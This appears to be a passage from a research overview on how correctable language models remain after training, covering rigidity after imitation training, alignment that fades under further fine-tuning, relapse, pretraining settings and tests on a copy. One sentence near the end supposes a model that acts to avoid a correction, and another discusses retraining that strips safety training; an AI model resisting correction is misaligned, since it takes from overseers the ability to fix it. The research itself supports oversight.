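Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of rigidity in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate worked mathematics solutions, with either 2 or 32 passes through the data, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The scores below weight mathematics and other subjects equally.

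| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The 32-pass model looked slightly better at first, but its token entropy was only 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the 2-pass model, so it rarely sampled alternatives. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger than the 2-pass model's, but its weights changed less.

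The repair averages the model's weights equally with those from before the imitation training, then restores the original values of a small group of units that contribute most to overconfident predictions. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0. The repaired model's gain of 12.1 points is large partly because the repair had lowered its starting score, so the final scores are the fairer comparison.

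Thirty-two passes is an extreme amount of training. In a similar test with an 8-billion-parameter agent, the overtrained version finished at 52.5, the moderately trained one at 53.8 and the repaired one at 53.9.

### Corrections that wear off

A correction can also succeed at first and then fade. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which looks at alignment training, the process of teaching a model to behave as its developers intend. "Resist" means that training a model toward the new behavior produces a higher loss than training it back to the old behavior, and does not imply any intention.

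To measure this, they fine-tuned a model in three stages, saved a checkpoint after each, and collected each checkpoint's answers to the same kinds of prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different starting weights and different texts, so some of the gap may come from texts that were easier to predict.

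The second experiment tested whether the new behavior lasted. Two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models that had seen more of the desired behavior started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before leveling off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

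Ji and colleagues attribute this to the small size of alignment datasets. In their theory, a disturbance such as further training affects the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, a little further training would disturb the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof treats the model as a data-compression program and assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, so the exact ratio may not hold in practice.

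*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to individual training examples. The examples that conflict most with an aligned model's predictions produce the largest gradients and pull the model back most strongly toward its earlier behavior. Developers could look for these examples before fine-tuning a corrected model on new data.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the pull works in both directions. When they fine-tuned models on harmful answers and then on benign ones, the bad behavior largely disappeared within a few steps, however long the harmful training had lasted. A fault that comes from fine-tuning may therefore be easy to correct, but one from pretraining could be harder to correct because the pull would be toward it.

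In the simplest version of their theory, the strength of the pull depends on how varied the model's answers are. Let *a* be the chance of an aligned answer. Let *N*₊ and *N*₋ be the sums of the squared token probabilities among aligned and misaligned answers, which are higher when the answers are less varied. If the two kinds of answer use different tokens, then, apart from a common factor:

pull on alignment = −a × N₊ + (1 − a) × N₋

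Suppose 90% of answers are aligned and the misaligned ones are spread evenly over ten possible first tokens, so *N*₋ is 0.1. If every aligned answer starts with the same token, *N*₊ is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If the aligned answers are also spread over ten tokens, the pull is only −0.08. In the experiments, as predicted, models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

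A corrected model may still carry traces of the old fault. Huang and colleagues trained models to show a behavior, removed it, and then trained them on it again. Among models that behaved alike before the final stage, those with more exposure to the behavior in the first stage relearned it faster. This was true of both good and bad behavior, so a model can pass a behavioral test and still relapse quickly if it is trained on the old behavior again. Their theory covers only fine-tuning on limited data, and they could not directly measure the forces it describes.

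### Pretraining for later correction

Developers usually choose the pretraining settings that give the lowest loss at the end of pretraining, but those settings may not produce the model that is easiest to change later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For one task, safety training, they mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general instructions, then scored the models' answers to harmful requests.

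Models with weight decay above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, including on safety. For the most heavily trained model, which had seen 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208 but gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. A weight decay of 1.0 also beat 0.1 on these tasks, despite a pretraining loss of 2.7064.

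Only the weight decay differed, so it must have caused the improvement, but the reason is less clear. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score on the new task, so a model can do well either because it learns more or because it starts with more useful internal features. More adaptable models also sometimes lost more of their earlier knowledge. Han and colleagues say that for very large or heavily trained models, a low pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

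A model's sensitivity to weight changes can be reduced by flattening its loss surface. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions that still work after the weights shift. They pretrained one version of a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW and another with the sharpness-aware method, then fine-tuned both on code until they reached the same loss. The loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.5 in the AdamW version and by 0.1 in the sharpness-aware version.

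The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but developers can save it for the end of training. Watts and colleagues applied it for 50 billion tokens to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one trained for the same number of tokens with the standard recipe. A heavily trained model can therefore be made less fragile without retraining it from scratch.

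A higher peak learning rate or a shorter decay phase also reduced forgetting, but sometimes raised pretraining loss. In one set of runs, decaying the learning rate for 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it for 5% gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Yano and colleagues likewise found that models, including overtrained ones, fine-tune better without any decay.

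### When developers can start again

Most deployed language models have fixed weights, so ordinary use does not make them less plastic. If a model proves hard to correct, its developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, as some training systems already do automatically when exploration collapses. They can reset the optimizer, which clears out-of-date averages but does not repair the weights. They can also train a replacement, and since companies often release new models anyway, they may be able to leave the fault out of the next one.

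These options work less well for a system that keeps learning while people use it. Its plasticity can continue to fall, and each return to a checkpoint erases what it has learned since then. If the system also writes its own training data or chooses its own learning rate, as self-editing models do, its choices could reduce its plasticity further.

Developers can publish a corrected version of a model, but they cannot make people who have already downloaded the old one use it. Someone who wants to correct a downloaded copy may have only the final weights, but the repair by Liu and colleagues needs the weights from before the excessive training.

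If developers find a fault only after much further training, the last checkpoint without it may be months old. If the fault arose early in pretraining, every usable checkpoint may contain it. The developers must then either repeat a large amount of training or correct a model that may be rigid or fragile.

One advantage of rigidity is that it would also hinder anyone trying to retrain a model for harmful purposes, so keeping a model easy to correct may also make it easier to retrain for harm. Han and colleagues tested safety training but not harmful training, so their results do not show how large this risk is. Sensitivity does not protect against harmful retraining, because a sensitive model can still learn a harmful task and may lose its safety training in the process.

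A model that could learn a correction but acts to avoid it is a separate problem, which tests of plasticity do not measure.

### Tests on a copy

Developers can check how correctable a model is before they need to correct it. The most direct way is to train a copy on a probe task, like the Vietnamese task that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used. The probe could be a harmless change in behavior that resembles a real correction, such as always stating the units in a calculation. After each major stage of training, the developers would train a new copy of the model on the same examples and record how many it needed to reach a set success rate and how much its other abilities declined.

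A single learning rate could give a misleading result, because the best rate may change as a model trains. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune each model at many rates and plot its loss on the new task against its loss on old data. Comparing these curves for an early and a late checkpoint helps to separate the possible problems:

| What happens to the copy | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
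| It learns slowly at every rate but keeps its old abilities | Rigid weights | Average with earlier weights, reset some units or return to a checkpoint |
| It learns well but loses old abilities | Sensitive weights | A lower learning rate or a period of sharpness-aware training |
| It learns with standard settings but not with the system's own | Poor self-tuning | Reset or fix the settings |
| It learns, but the change fades after unrelated training | A shallow correction | More varied examples of the correct behavior |

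The last row also requires the developers to continue training the corrected copy on ordinary data and then test it again. This is worth doing after a real correction too, since a model that behaves well at first may still relapse.

Two checks require no training. Developers can test how sensitive each checkpoint is to weight changes by adding the same amount of random noise to its weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They can also measure token entropy before reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, low entropy distinguished the rigid model from the healthy one when accuracy did not. Neither check can replace the probe, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no internal measure that reliably tracked the loss of plasticity in their models.

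All of these tests work by comparison, so developers should start them early in training. If they first run the probe when a fault appears, they will have to rerun it on old checkpoints to find out whether the model has become harder to correct.
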